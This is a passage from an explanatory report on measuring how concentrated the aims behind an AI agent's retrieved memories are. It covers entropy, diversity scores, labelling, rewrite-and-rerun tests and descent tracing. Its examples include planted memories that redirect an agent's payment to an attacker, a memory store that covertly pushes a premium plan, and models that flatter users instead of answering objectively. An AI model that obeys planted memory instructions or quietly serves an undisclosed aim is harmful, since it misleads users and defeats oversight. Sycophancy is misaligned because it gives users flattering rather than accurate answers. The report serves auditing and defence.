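The added entropy comes entirely from variety within one aim. If the 24 entries all promoted the premium plan, entry entropy would still be 4.58 bits, but aim entropy would be zero. High entry entropy therefore does not guarantee any minimum aim entropy.

Concentration of retrievals on a few entries is good evidence of concentrated aims, because aim entropy can't exceed entry entropy and the leading aim's share is at least as large as the leading entry's. For example, if one entry accounts for half of all retrievals, some aim accounts for at least half too. However, low concentration across entries is no evidence against concentrated aims.

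An auditor who knows that no aim has more than *r* entries does get a floor, because the entropy within an aim can't exceed log₂ *r*:

*H*(aim) ≥ *H*(entry) − log₂ *r*

After the split, *r* is 16 and the floor is 4.58 − 4 = 0.58 bits. But finding *r* requires knowing which entries share an aim, and anyone who knows that may as well compute the aim shares directly.

Aim entropy can also be misleading when there are few aims. The maximum for two aims is 1 bit, so normalised aim entropy in the example is 0.92, which suggests an even spread. The 67% share is more informative here.

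Topic shares constrain aim shares only as far as topic and aim are related. An aim's overall share is the average of its shares within the topics, weighted by how often each topic comes up. Knowing that the topics are equally common doesn't tell an auditor what those within-topic shares are. In terms of entropy, the floor that topics provide is the mutual information between topic and aim:

*H*(aim) ≥ *I*(topic; aim) = *H*(topic) − *H*(topic | aim)

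Mutual information measures how much knowing the topic reduces uncertainty about the aim. If each of the four topics had its own aim, mutual information would be 2 bits, and an even spread over topics would guarantee an even spread over aims. If every retrieval about billing and technical support went to the premium plan, and none about the other two topics did, mutual information would be 1 bit. In the example, 67% of retrievals on every topic go to the premium plan. Knowing the topic doesn't reduce uncertainty about the aim, so mutual information is zero, and an even spread over topics doesn't guarantee an even spread over aims.

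An aim that suits almost any task, such as selling a product or pleasing the user, is probably close to this last case. The first formula does not hold for an entry with two aims, unless the auditor treats the combination as a separate aim.

### Counting similar entries together

The effective numbers used so far treat any two entries as wholly different. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, objected to the same habit in ecology, where standard measures rate six species of barnacle as just as diverse as six dramatically different species. Their remedy is to give each pair of species a similarity *Z*ᵢⱼ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). With retrieval shares in place of species abundances, the effective number of order 2 becomes

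*D* = 1 / ΣᵢΣⱼ *p*ᵢ *Z*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ

The double sum is the average similarity of two retrievals drawn at random with replacement. If different entries always have similarity 0, it reduces to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

Ignoring similarity between species makes a community look more diverse than it is, and can change which of two communities looks more diverse. One example in the paper uses counts of six butterfly species from a rainforest in Ecuador. With all species treated as unrelated, *D* is 3.7 in the canopy and 3.2 in the undergrowth. With a similarity of 0.5 for species of the same genus, *D* is 2.4 in the canopy and 2.8 in the undergrowth. The order reverses because 72% of the canopy butterflies belonged to one genus, compared with 41% of those in the undergrowth.

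Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, developed a related effective number for machine-learning data. It starts from a matrix *K* holding the similarity of every pair of items. For a retrieval log, each of the *R* retrievals is an item. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*R*, numbers that describe how the collection divides into independent directions of variation. If two items are always either identical or wholly different, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the shares of each group of identical items. The Vendi score is then the order-1 effective number of groups.

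Both measures require someone to decide what makes two entries similar. The same log gives very different answers under four possible rules:

| Entries count as identical if they | Order 2, original | Order 2, after the split | Vendi, original | Vendi, after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the same entry | 8.0 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 24.0 |
| Paraphrase each other | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Share a topic | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
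| Share an aim | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

After the split, the store effectively has 24 different memories or fewer than two, depending on the rule. None of these answers is wrong. Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity is subjective in that it depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it.

A rule based on topic can't detect the problem. Suppose a second store has the original counts, but its four leading entries serve four different aims, while the other eight still help to solve customers' problems. The topic rule would give 4.0 for both stores, while the aim rule would give 1.8 for the first and 4.5 for the second.

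When items can be partly similar, the choice of formula also affects the result. The order-2 measure ranks collections in the same order as their average dissimilarity, which can be high even when a collection contains clusters of duplicates. Friedman and Dieng describe a molecule-generating program whose output was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but the least diverse by Vendi score, because it included many exact or near copies.

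### Would an embedding model notice the aim?

The easiest source of similarity scores is the embedding model that the memory system already uses. It would probably give high scores to entries that share the words "premium plan". It might give low scores to entries that promote the plan in different ways, such as one that praises faster connections, another that mentions priority support and a third that offers a free trial.

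Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures on embeddings in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one respect at a time, such as the number of topics or how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. The best measure, Graph Entropy, averaged 0.88 and the Vendi score averaged 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives.

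These results came from an embedding model trained to recognise similar meanings. With a model trained on writing style instead, the measures could no longer track diversity of meaning. The test didn't cover aims, but the same reasoning applies. If an embedding mostly reflects topic, a diversity score computed from it will too, whatever the formula.

### One disposition across many topics

The shared aim discussed so far is hypothetical, but some experiments have tested whether memories on varied subjects can push an agent in one direction on unrelated tasks.

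Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built MEMDRIFT, a set of 105 scenarios in which an agent fills in the settings of a software tool. Each scenario includes five or six memories about the user's private life. In one group, these memories suggest an impatient person, such as someone who eats fast, times showers, speed-reads and hates queues. Such memories are spread over food, washing, books and shopping, but they all push the agent towards speed.

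The other four dispositions were frugality, minimalism, comfort with risk and reluctance to ask for approval. The tasks came from seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law, where these private habits should not have affected the agent's decisions. In one scenario, a user's habit of skimming novels led the agent to choose a quick check instead of a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue.

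For each scenario, the researchers measured the fraction of critical settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it had without memories. Across eight models, this degradation rate was 0.38–0.83 with the biased memories and 0.05–0.12 with neutral memories of similar length and detail.

Some of the effect came from shared words, such as "economy" in both a travel anecdote and a tool setting. To check this, the researchers gave each scenario memories from a different scenario with the same disposition, making sure they shared no key terms with the new task. The excess degradation fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. The disposition therefore carried over to tasks the memories weren't tailored to, though much less strongly in GPT-5.4.

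An experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, suggests that this happens because the biased memories act much like a standing instruction. Dabas and colleagues compared the model's internal activity when they told it outright to favour a disposition with its activity when they told it to do the opposite. The biased memories, which were anecdotes about someone's private life, shifted the activity in the same direction as the instruction to favour the disposition. Reversing that shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

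Storing a memory can make the problem worse. The bias persisted with each of three common memory frameworks, which often dropped the personal context and saved the preference as a general rule, so a note about queues in shops could then apply to anything.

MEMDRIFT doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A language model revised each scenario over up to four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so the rates describe a worst case. A disposition such as impatience is also simpler than a long-term goal, though it counts as an "aim" here because an entry on any topic can push the agent towards it.

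When the researchers varied the fraction of biased memories in the prompt, even a small fraction could produce nearly the full effect. An aim with 67% of retrievals may therefore have little more influence than one with 20%, so a low aim share is only weak evidence that the aim has little influence.

Chat assistants show a similar lack of separation between topics. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines cross-domain leakage as an answer inappropriately influenced by irrelevant memories from another area of the user's life. In 200 test cases, 18 models had a median failure rate of 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 model. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which suggests that particular memories caused most of them.

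The cases were deliberately difficult, and a case counted as a failure if any of three attempts gave a bad answer. Leakage also doesn't have to involve an aim, since a model may mention an irrelevant fact. The results are better evidence that a memory can influence answers outside its topic than that several memories combine to serve one aim.

The benchmark's other main test comes closer to measuring a shared aim. It checked whether stored beliefs led models to agree with the user when they should have answered objectively, and the median failure rate was about 97%. Switching memory off reduced these failures substantially but did not eliminate them, so part of the tendency to please came from the models themselves. A complete list of the aims in a memory store would therefore miss any aim that comes from the model.

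### New words, familiar content

In long conversations between models, wording can also stay varied while content narrows. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds with no set task. They repeated this three times for each of five models. The agents kept using new words, but the content of their conversations soon stopped moving further from its starting point. The average cosine distance between the text of the first 10 rounds and that of the last 500 was only 0.192. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length covered a wider range of content.

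Making the wording more random didn't move conversations further from their starting point. Raising one model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 2 increased its vocabulary about 36-fold, but that distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02. This is an extreme case, because much of the text at the highest setting was incoherent.

The researchers also tried to make memory retrieval less repetitive. Their retrieval rule did the following:

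- It filtered out near-duplicates and divided the space between recent and older rounds.
- It grouped candidate memories by topic and chose one from each group before filling the remaining space.
- It excluded any memory chosen in two successive rounds from the next two.

This resembles what a developer might do to improve a concentration score. It produced no statistically reliable increase in content diversity, either within a conversation or between separate runs.

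The experiment had only three runs per model in each condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Removing long-term memory altogether did not reliably help either. The agents still had the recent conversation in their prompts, which may have kept them close to what they had already been doing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about retrieval in general.

The study by Kong and colleagues is only an analogy for the question of aims, because it measured similarity of content, and agents could discuss the same content with different aims or different content with the same aim. The agents' content narrowed even though their words varied, much as the aim in the customer-service store stays the same across varied topics.

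In one attempted remedy, the researchers rewarded a model for diverse output. Separate runs became less alike, but only because each run repeated its own kind of nonsense. Training an agent to score well on diversity could fail in the same way.

### When a shared aim is what the user wants

Most of what an agent recalls may serve a single aim because the user asked for that. Someone saving for a house might want an assistant to remember this when planning meals, comparing phone contracts, booking holidays and choosing presents. Entries on those four topics could all serve the same aim, and an assistant that spread its recall evenly over unrelated aims would be less useful.

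The leading aim's share of retrievals matters less than what the aim is and who chose it. In the customer-service example, if the agent replaced every premium-plan entry with one that helped solve the customer's problem, a single aim would take 100% of retrievals and aim entropy would fall to zero. The store would look worse by any measure of aim concentration, but most customers would prefer it. Even promoting the premium plan might be legitimate if the company had openly told the agent to do so.

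Trying to keep memories within their own topics can make an agent much worse at answering questions that depend on memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that admitted only memories whose cosine similarity to the query exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average cross-domain leakage from 50% to 0%, but it raised the failure rate on questions that needed the user's memories from 20% to 97%.

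Some useful connections between topics are also hard to recognise. Dabas and colleagues give the example of a user who follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which is relevant to planning meals because it implies that the user is vegetarian. In 50 cases of this harder kind, a language model judging relevance kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

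An aim can be legitimate for some tasks and not for others. The user's thrift should influence the weekly shop, but not how many backups the agent keeps of an employer's records. An aim's overall share of retrievals doesn't show which tasks the aim influences. Suppose two-thirds of an agent's retrievals are for household tasks and one-third are for work. If saving money accounts for all the household retrievals and none of the work ones, its overall share is 67%. If it accounts for 67% of each, the overall share is the same, but the aim now also affects the employer's records.

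Breaking down an aim's share by type of task would distinguish the two agents. In this case, the agent whose aim depends on the topic is safer, but that isn't always true, because some aims, such as keeping the user's passwords private, should apply to every task.

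## How can the aims behind retrieved memories be measured?

An auditor can label the entries by aim, which takes the least work and directly gives each aim's share of retrievals. Changing an entry and rerunning the agent shows whether that entry affects what the agent does. Tracing which later entries were derived from an entry shows how far its influence may have spread through the store.

### Labelling entries by aim

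Labelling takes four steps:

1. Write a list of possible aims, each with a definition and a few example entries.
2. Have people or a language model mark every aim that each entry would push the agent towards. An entry may have several aims or none.
3. Have at least two people label the same sample independently, and compare their answers with each other and with the model's.
4. For each aim, add up the retrieval counts of the entries that serve it and divide by all retrievals.

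*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest, which measures the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. A language model labels a daily sample of posts, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The sample favours posts with many views and high risk scores, and the system reweights the results to remove the bias this causes.

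For a large memory store, an auditor could use a simpler method and draw 200 entries at random with replacement, giving each entry a chance proportional to its retrieval count. The fraction of draws that serve an aim estimates that aim's share of retrievals to within about 7 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the list of aims. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a system that arranges an agent's current work as nested purposes, from the broadest to the most immediate, and an auditor must similarly choose a level. In the customer-service store of 12 entries, the leading aim could account for 100% of retrievals (handling customers' requests), 67% (selling the premium plan) or 17% (selling the plan to people who want refunds). It is best to fix the list before looking at the retrieval counts, because an auditor who has seen them can easily pick the level that gives the expected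 answer.

Entries with several aims need a counting rule. Suppose the four entries that promote the plan also help to solve the customer's problem. If each retrieval counts in full for every aim it serves, promoting the plan accounts for 67% of retrievals and problem-solving for 100%. If each retrieval is split equally between its aims, the shares are 33% and 67%. Splitting makes promotion look half as common just because the entries also help the customer, so counting in full is the better rule for an audit, even though the shares then add up to more than 100%.

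Some memory systems already attach goals to entries. In *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels each step of an agent's work with its current goal, the type of action and the kinds of detail involved. The labels help the agent retrieve the right fact among similar ones, such as hotel prices for different days of a trip. But a typical goal label is "Day 2 Itinerary", which is closer to a topic than to an aim. Each step also gets only one goal label, for the agent's goal at the time, so a sales lesson written while handling a refund would probably carry the refund's label.

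Raw agreement between labellers can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If two people each mark 30 of 100 entries as serving an aim, they would be expected to agree on 58 by chance. If they actually agree on 85, Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, is (85 − 58) / (100 − 58) = 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa often means that the definition is unclear. Even when kappa is high, the labels may be wrong, because people who read entries one at a time may all miss an aim that is only visible across several.

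### How labelling errors distort an aim's share

Suppose a labeller recognises 80% of the retrievals that serve an aim (the sensitivity, *r*) and wrongly marks 10% of those that don't (the false positive rate, *f*). If the aim's true share is θ, the formula that Dobi and colleagues use gives

measured share = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

For a true share of 67%, this is (0.8 × 0.67) + (0.1 × 0.33), or about 57%.

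| True share | 0% | 1% | 10% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured share | 10% | 11% | 17% | 33% | 57% | 80% |

With these error rates, the labeller overstates the share of any aim behind less than one-third of retrievals and understates the share of any aim behind more than that. The relative error is largest for rare aims. When an aim's true share is 1%, more than nine in ten of the retrievals marked as serving it are mislabelled.

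Rearranging the formula gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here it recovers the 67%. An auditor must estimate *r* and *f* from examples that people have labelled carefully, which adds uncertainty. With 100 examples that serve the aim and 100 that don't, the 95% interval for the corrected share would be about 59% to 75%, before any sampling error in the measured share. At this share, an error in *r* shifts the result twice as much as the same error in *f*, so more of the checked entries should be ones that serve the aim. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the checks adaptively to narrow the interval.

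The correction can't make up for a poor labeller. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when *r* is only slightly higher than *f*. If they differ by 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the measured share becomes ten points in the corrected share. A labeller that misses most cases can also make a common aim look rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model checking the work of transaction agents in production caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. A reported rate near zero therefore gave almost no information about the true rate.

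Error rates may also not hold for new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's error rates on 164 pairs of items from peer reviews and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The larger set included comparisons between two human reviewers, which the smaller set did not. Similarly, a labeller tested on blatant sales pitches may do worse on subtle ones.

Labeling mistakes affect an aim's measured share most when they involve frequently retrieved entries. In the customer-service store, failing to mark one of the four most retrieved entries as serving the sales aim would cut that aim's share from 67% to 50%, while wrongly marking one of the other eight would add only 4 points. People should therefore check the most retrieved entries themselves.

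### Why embedding distance is a poor substitute

Embedding distance would avoid labelling altogether. Lam and colleagues propose it as a measure of semantic drift, the gradual loss of a memory's original meaning through rewriting:

drift = 1 − cos(embedding of current memory, embedding of original record)

They call this a "tractable proxy" and don't test it. They list goal drift as a separate problem and give no formula for it.

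One of their examples shows why the proxy may miss a change of direction. After several rounds of summarising, a memory that a user likes mildly spicy food becomes a memory that they love very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Both versions are about liking spicy food, so their embeddings would probably be close.

Arguments for and against a claim offer a more direct test, since they share a topic but support opposite conclusions. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed three embedding models to find arguments on a stated side. Even with the best model, 39.7% of the results had the right topic but the wrong side. If each side had the same number of arguments, a model that ignored the instruction would get about 50%. A slower model that read each query and argument together lowered the figure only to 38.5%.

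Further training cut the best model's wrong-side results to 2% but also made the model worse at matching topics. On another set of arguments, the share of results that took the requested side but on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Training a model to recognise aims might also make it worse at matching topics, and would require labelled examples.

These results show that embeddings of texts with opposite aims can be close together. They don't test whether embeddings of texts with the same aim are far apart when their topics differ, which matters more for the customer-service store. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) compares distances between embeddings with the associations that experts make. Similarly, an auditor could have people group a small sample of 30 entries by aim, then check whether entries in the same group are closer together than entries that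 share only a topic.

Research on news recommendation offers a better model because it often treats topic and viewpoint as separate properties. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Reiter-Haas and Lex, 2025) proposes scoring a list by the average distance between pairs of articles, with one distance for topic and another for framing (such as health or security). In an invented example that weights the two distances equally, four articles score 0.33 if their topics vary but their framing is the same, and 0.75 if both vary.

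For an audit, it is better to report the two distances separately. Two randomly drawn retrievals from the customer-service store differ in topic 75% of the time and in aim 44% of the time, giving a combined score of 0.60, the average of the two. If every entry promoted the plan, the combined score would still be 0.375, even though the aims would not vary.

An auditor who already groups entries by topic could also check each group for different aims. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) does something similar with company reviews, using a language model to split any topic whose documents express opposing meanings.

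### Changing an entry and rerunning the agent

A label describes the aim an entry appears to serve, but the agent may ignore the entry. *DriftGuard* directly tests an entry's effect on the agent. In its opening example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories, including a harmless one that looks suspicious and a routine-looking one that directs the payment to an attacker. Only changing the routine-looking memory prevents the theft.

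The test works as follows:

1. Restore the agent and its tools to their state just before an action.
2. Have a language model rewrite one retrieved memory, removing the suspected harmful instruction but keeping the harmless facts.
3. Let the agent finish the task with the original memory, and again with the rewritten one, using the same random seed.
4. Record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a rule violation or turned a failed task into a success.
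5. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result for each of these four outcomes.

The agents retrieved four memories at a time, so testing all of them at one action takes about 15 runs (three with the original memories and 12 with one memory rewritten). That is too slow for live use, so the researchers trained a small model to predict the four outcomes before the agent acts. They compared it with general-purpose models, the best of which was Claude Opus 5. The next table shows the results for agents running GPT-5.6 Luna when each detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories. The last column is calculated from the others.

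| Test set | Harmful memories among those retrieved | Caught by Claude Opus 5 | Caught by *DriftGuard* | Share of *DriftGuard*'s flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6% | 53% | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 11% | 56% | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4% | 40% | 55% | 19% |

*DriftGuard* caught more harmful memories than Claude Opus 5 on every test set, but most of its flags would be wrong at this setting. It had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same test sets, while Claude Opus 5 had only a few examples in its prompt.

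As a live defence, *DriftGuard* rewrites the memories it flags. On one benchmark, it cut the success rate of attacks that use planted memories activated by a trigger from 77% to 3%, and the agent's task success rose from 12% to 56%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task. Running the full comparisons live would be about 20 times slower.

*DriftGuard* tests for harm, so an auditor would have to adapt it to measure aims. Promoting a premium plan might not break any rule or spoil any task. Only the first outcome, a changed action, would then register, and it doesn't show the direction of the change. The auditor could instead check whether the agent promoted the plan, and count changes both toward and away from promoting it.

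Suppose the agent promotes the plan in 70 of 100 refund requests with the original billing entry and in 30 with a neutral rewrite. The rewrite stops the promotion in 45 requests and starts one in 5, so the entry's net effect is 40 percentage points. Counting only the 45 would overstate the effect, because some of those changes are random variation. The 30 remaining promotions must come from elsewhere, such as other entries, the agent's permanent instructions or the model itself.

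#### When several entries have the same effect

Testing one entry at a time fails if another entry can produce the same effect. Suppose two paraphrases in a prompt both promote the plan, and either is enough to produce the 40-point effect. Rewriting only one changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes the same problem in tests that hide part of a document to see whether an answer depends on it. The answer can stay the same if the fact also appears elsewhere.

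The Shapley value handles duplicates better. It averages an entry's added effect over every order in which the entries could be added to the prompt. Each paraphrase adds 40 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so both get 20. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends equal credit for duplicated agents and reports that scores based on removing one agent at a time collapse.

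The amount of computation grows quickly because the calculation needs a result for every combination of entries. Four entries have 16 combinations, but 20 have more than a million. *MaxShapley* (2025) needs less computation because it uses a language model to judge how well each source supports each point in the finished answer. However, like labelling, this doesn't test what the agent would have done without the source.

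For an audit, the simplest solution is to label each entry by its aim, then rewrite all the entries that share an aim at the same time. This measures the aim's total effect, even if the entries duplicate one another. The method depends on the labels, so it could miss a group of entries that look innocent separately but cause harm together. *DriftGuard* cites an attack of this kind, and the paper's method changes only one memory at a time.

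### Tracing descent

An entry can influence later entries even if the agent stops retrieving it. Suppose an entry tells the agent to mention the premium plan whenever a customer wants a refund. The agent handles 30 refunds this way, then reviews its records and writes a new lesson that good refund conversations begin with the plan. If the auditor deletes the original entry, the new lesson remains, and the agent could write another like it from the 30 records.

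*More Memory, Worse Agents* describes a way to track this. Each record of a completed task lists the identifiers of the stored lessons that were in the agent's prompt during the task. When the agent writes a new lesson from several records, the new lesson's "parents" are all the lessons listed in those records. The identifiers stay in the records even after the agent deletes the lessons.

An auditor can then count an entry together with its descendants. In the ten-entry store, the leading entry has 40 of the 100 retrievals. If the fourth and sixth entries (8 and 5 retrievals) descend from it, the family has 53%. The store must log each entry's parents from the beginning, since an auditor can't reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

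The paper's argument that deleting only a parent leaves its descendants in place follows from its definitions. Whether those descendants carry the same error is an empirical question, and the evidence is weak. In most of six settings, lessons with a suspect parent were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 points. But "suspect" meant only that tasks using the lesson succeeded less often, which could happen because the tasks were harder. The researchers report no group sizes and hadn't checked the figures against the detailed logs.

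In a separate comparison, agents either stored the guidance they wrote or discarded it after one task, and kept the task records in both cases. Discarding the guidance raised success from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama 4 Scout on simulated household tasks, and from 92.7% to 96.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Storing guidance was therefore harmful in these tests, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of inherited errors from that of repeatedly using the same bad guidance.

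Descent tracing works worst for the most dominant entries. A parent link shows only that an entry was in the prompt, not that it influenced what the agent did. The leading entry in the ten-entry store appears in 80% of prompts. If the agent writes a lesson from five randomly chosen task records, the chance that at least one of them lists this entry is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. A harmless note about a peanut allergy could therefore be recorded as an ancestor of nearly every lesson the agent writes.

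An auditor could narrow the family by keeping only descendants that share the parent's aim, or by having the agent write the lesson again from records that don't list the parent. Tracing can also miss descendants. If the agent copies advice into a project file and later learns it from there, the link is lost unless the log also covers files.

Descent also complicates Lam and colleagues' proposal to correct drifted memories against a permanent log of the agent's original interactions. This would help if a summary had misrepresented the log. But if the log contains 30 conversations in which a bad entry led the agent to promote the plan, a memory rebuilt from it could reintroduce the same aim.

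### What the three methods cost

For the customer-service agent's 120 queries, with two entries per query and one action each, the work would be roughly as follows:

| Method | Work for one month's audit | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 36 labels, if three people read all 12 entries | Unclear definitions and subtle aims |
| Changing one entry at a time | 1,080 agent runs, or 180 for a sample of 20 queries | Entries that duplicate or depend on each other |
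| Tracing descent | No extra runs, but complete logs from the start | Links without influence |

Labelling is the natural first step, because the auditor needs some idea of which aim to look for before using the other methods. The auditor can then rewrite all the entries for the leading aim and rerun a sample of queries. Tracing is most useful if the developer decides to delete something and needs to know what else to check.

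### Has anyone measured concentration by aim?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured retrieval concentration by aim in a deployed agent. Companies may have measured it privately, since they hold the logs.

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) comes fairly close to measuring the aims behind retrieved memories. It uses a language model to group an agent's searches by what the agent was trying to find, then measures how much the results of successive searches in each group overlap. However, the groups describe the purpose of the search, which can differ from the aim of the entries it returns. For example, a search for refund rules could return an entry that promotes the premium plan.

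Yang and colleagues' system would make such a study easier because it stores a goal label with each memory. But it also ranks memories partly by how well their labels match the current goal, so concentrated recall should be normal for an agent that works on one goal for a month. An auditor would therefore have to compare the agent's recall with the mix of goals its users had set. Developers have a reason to adopt this kind of retrieval, since the system outperformed the strongest alternative by 35.6% in the researchers' tests.
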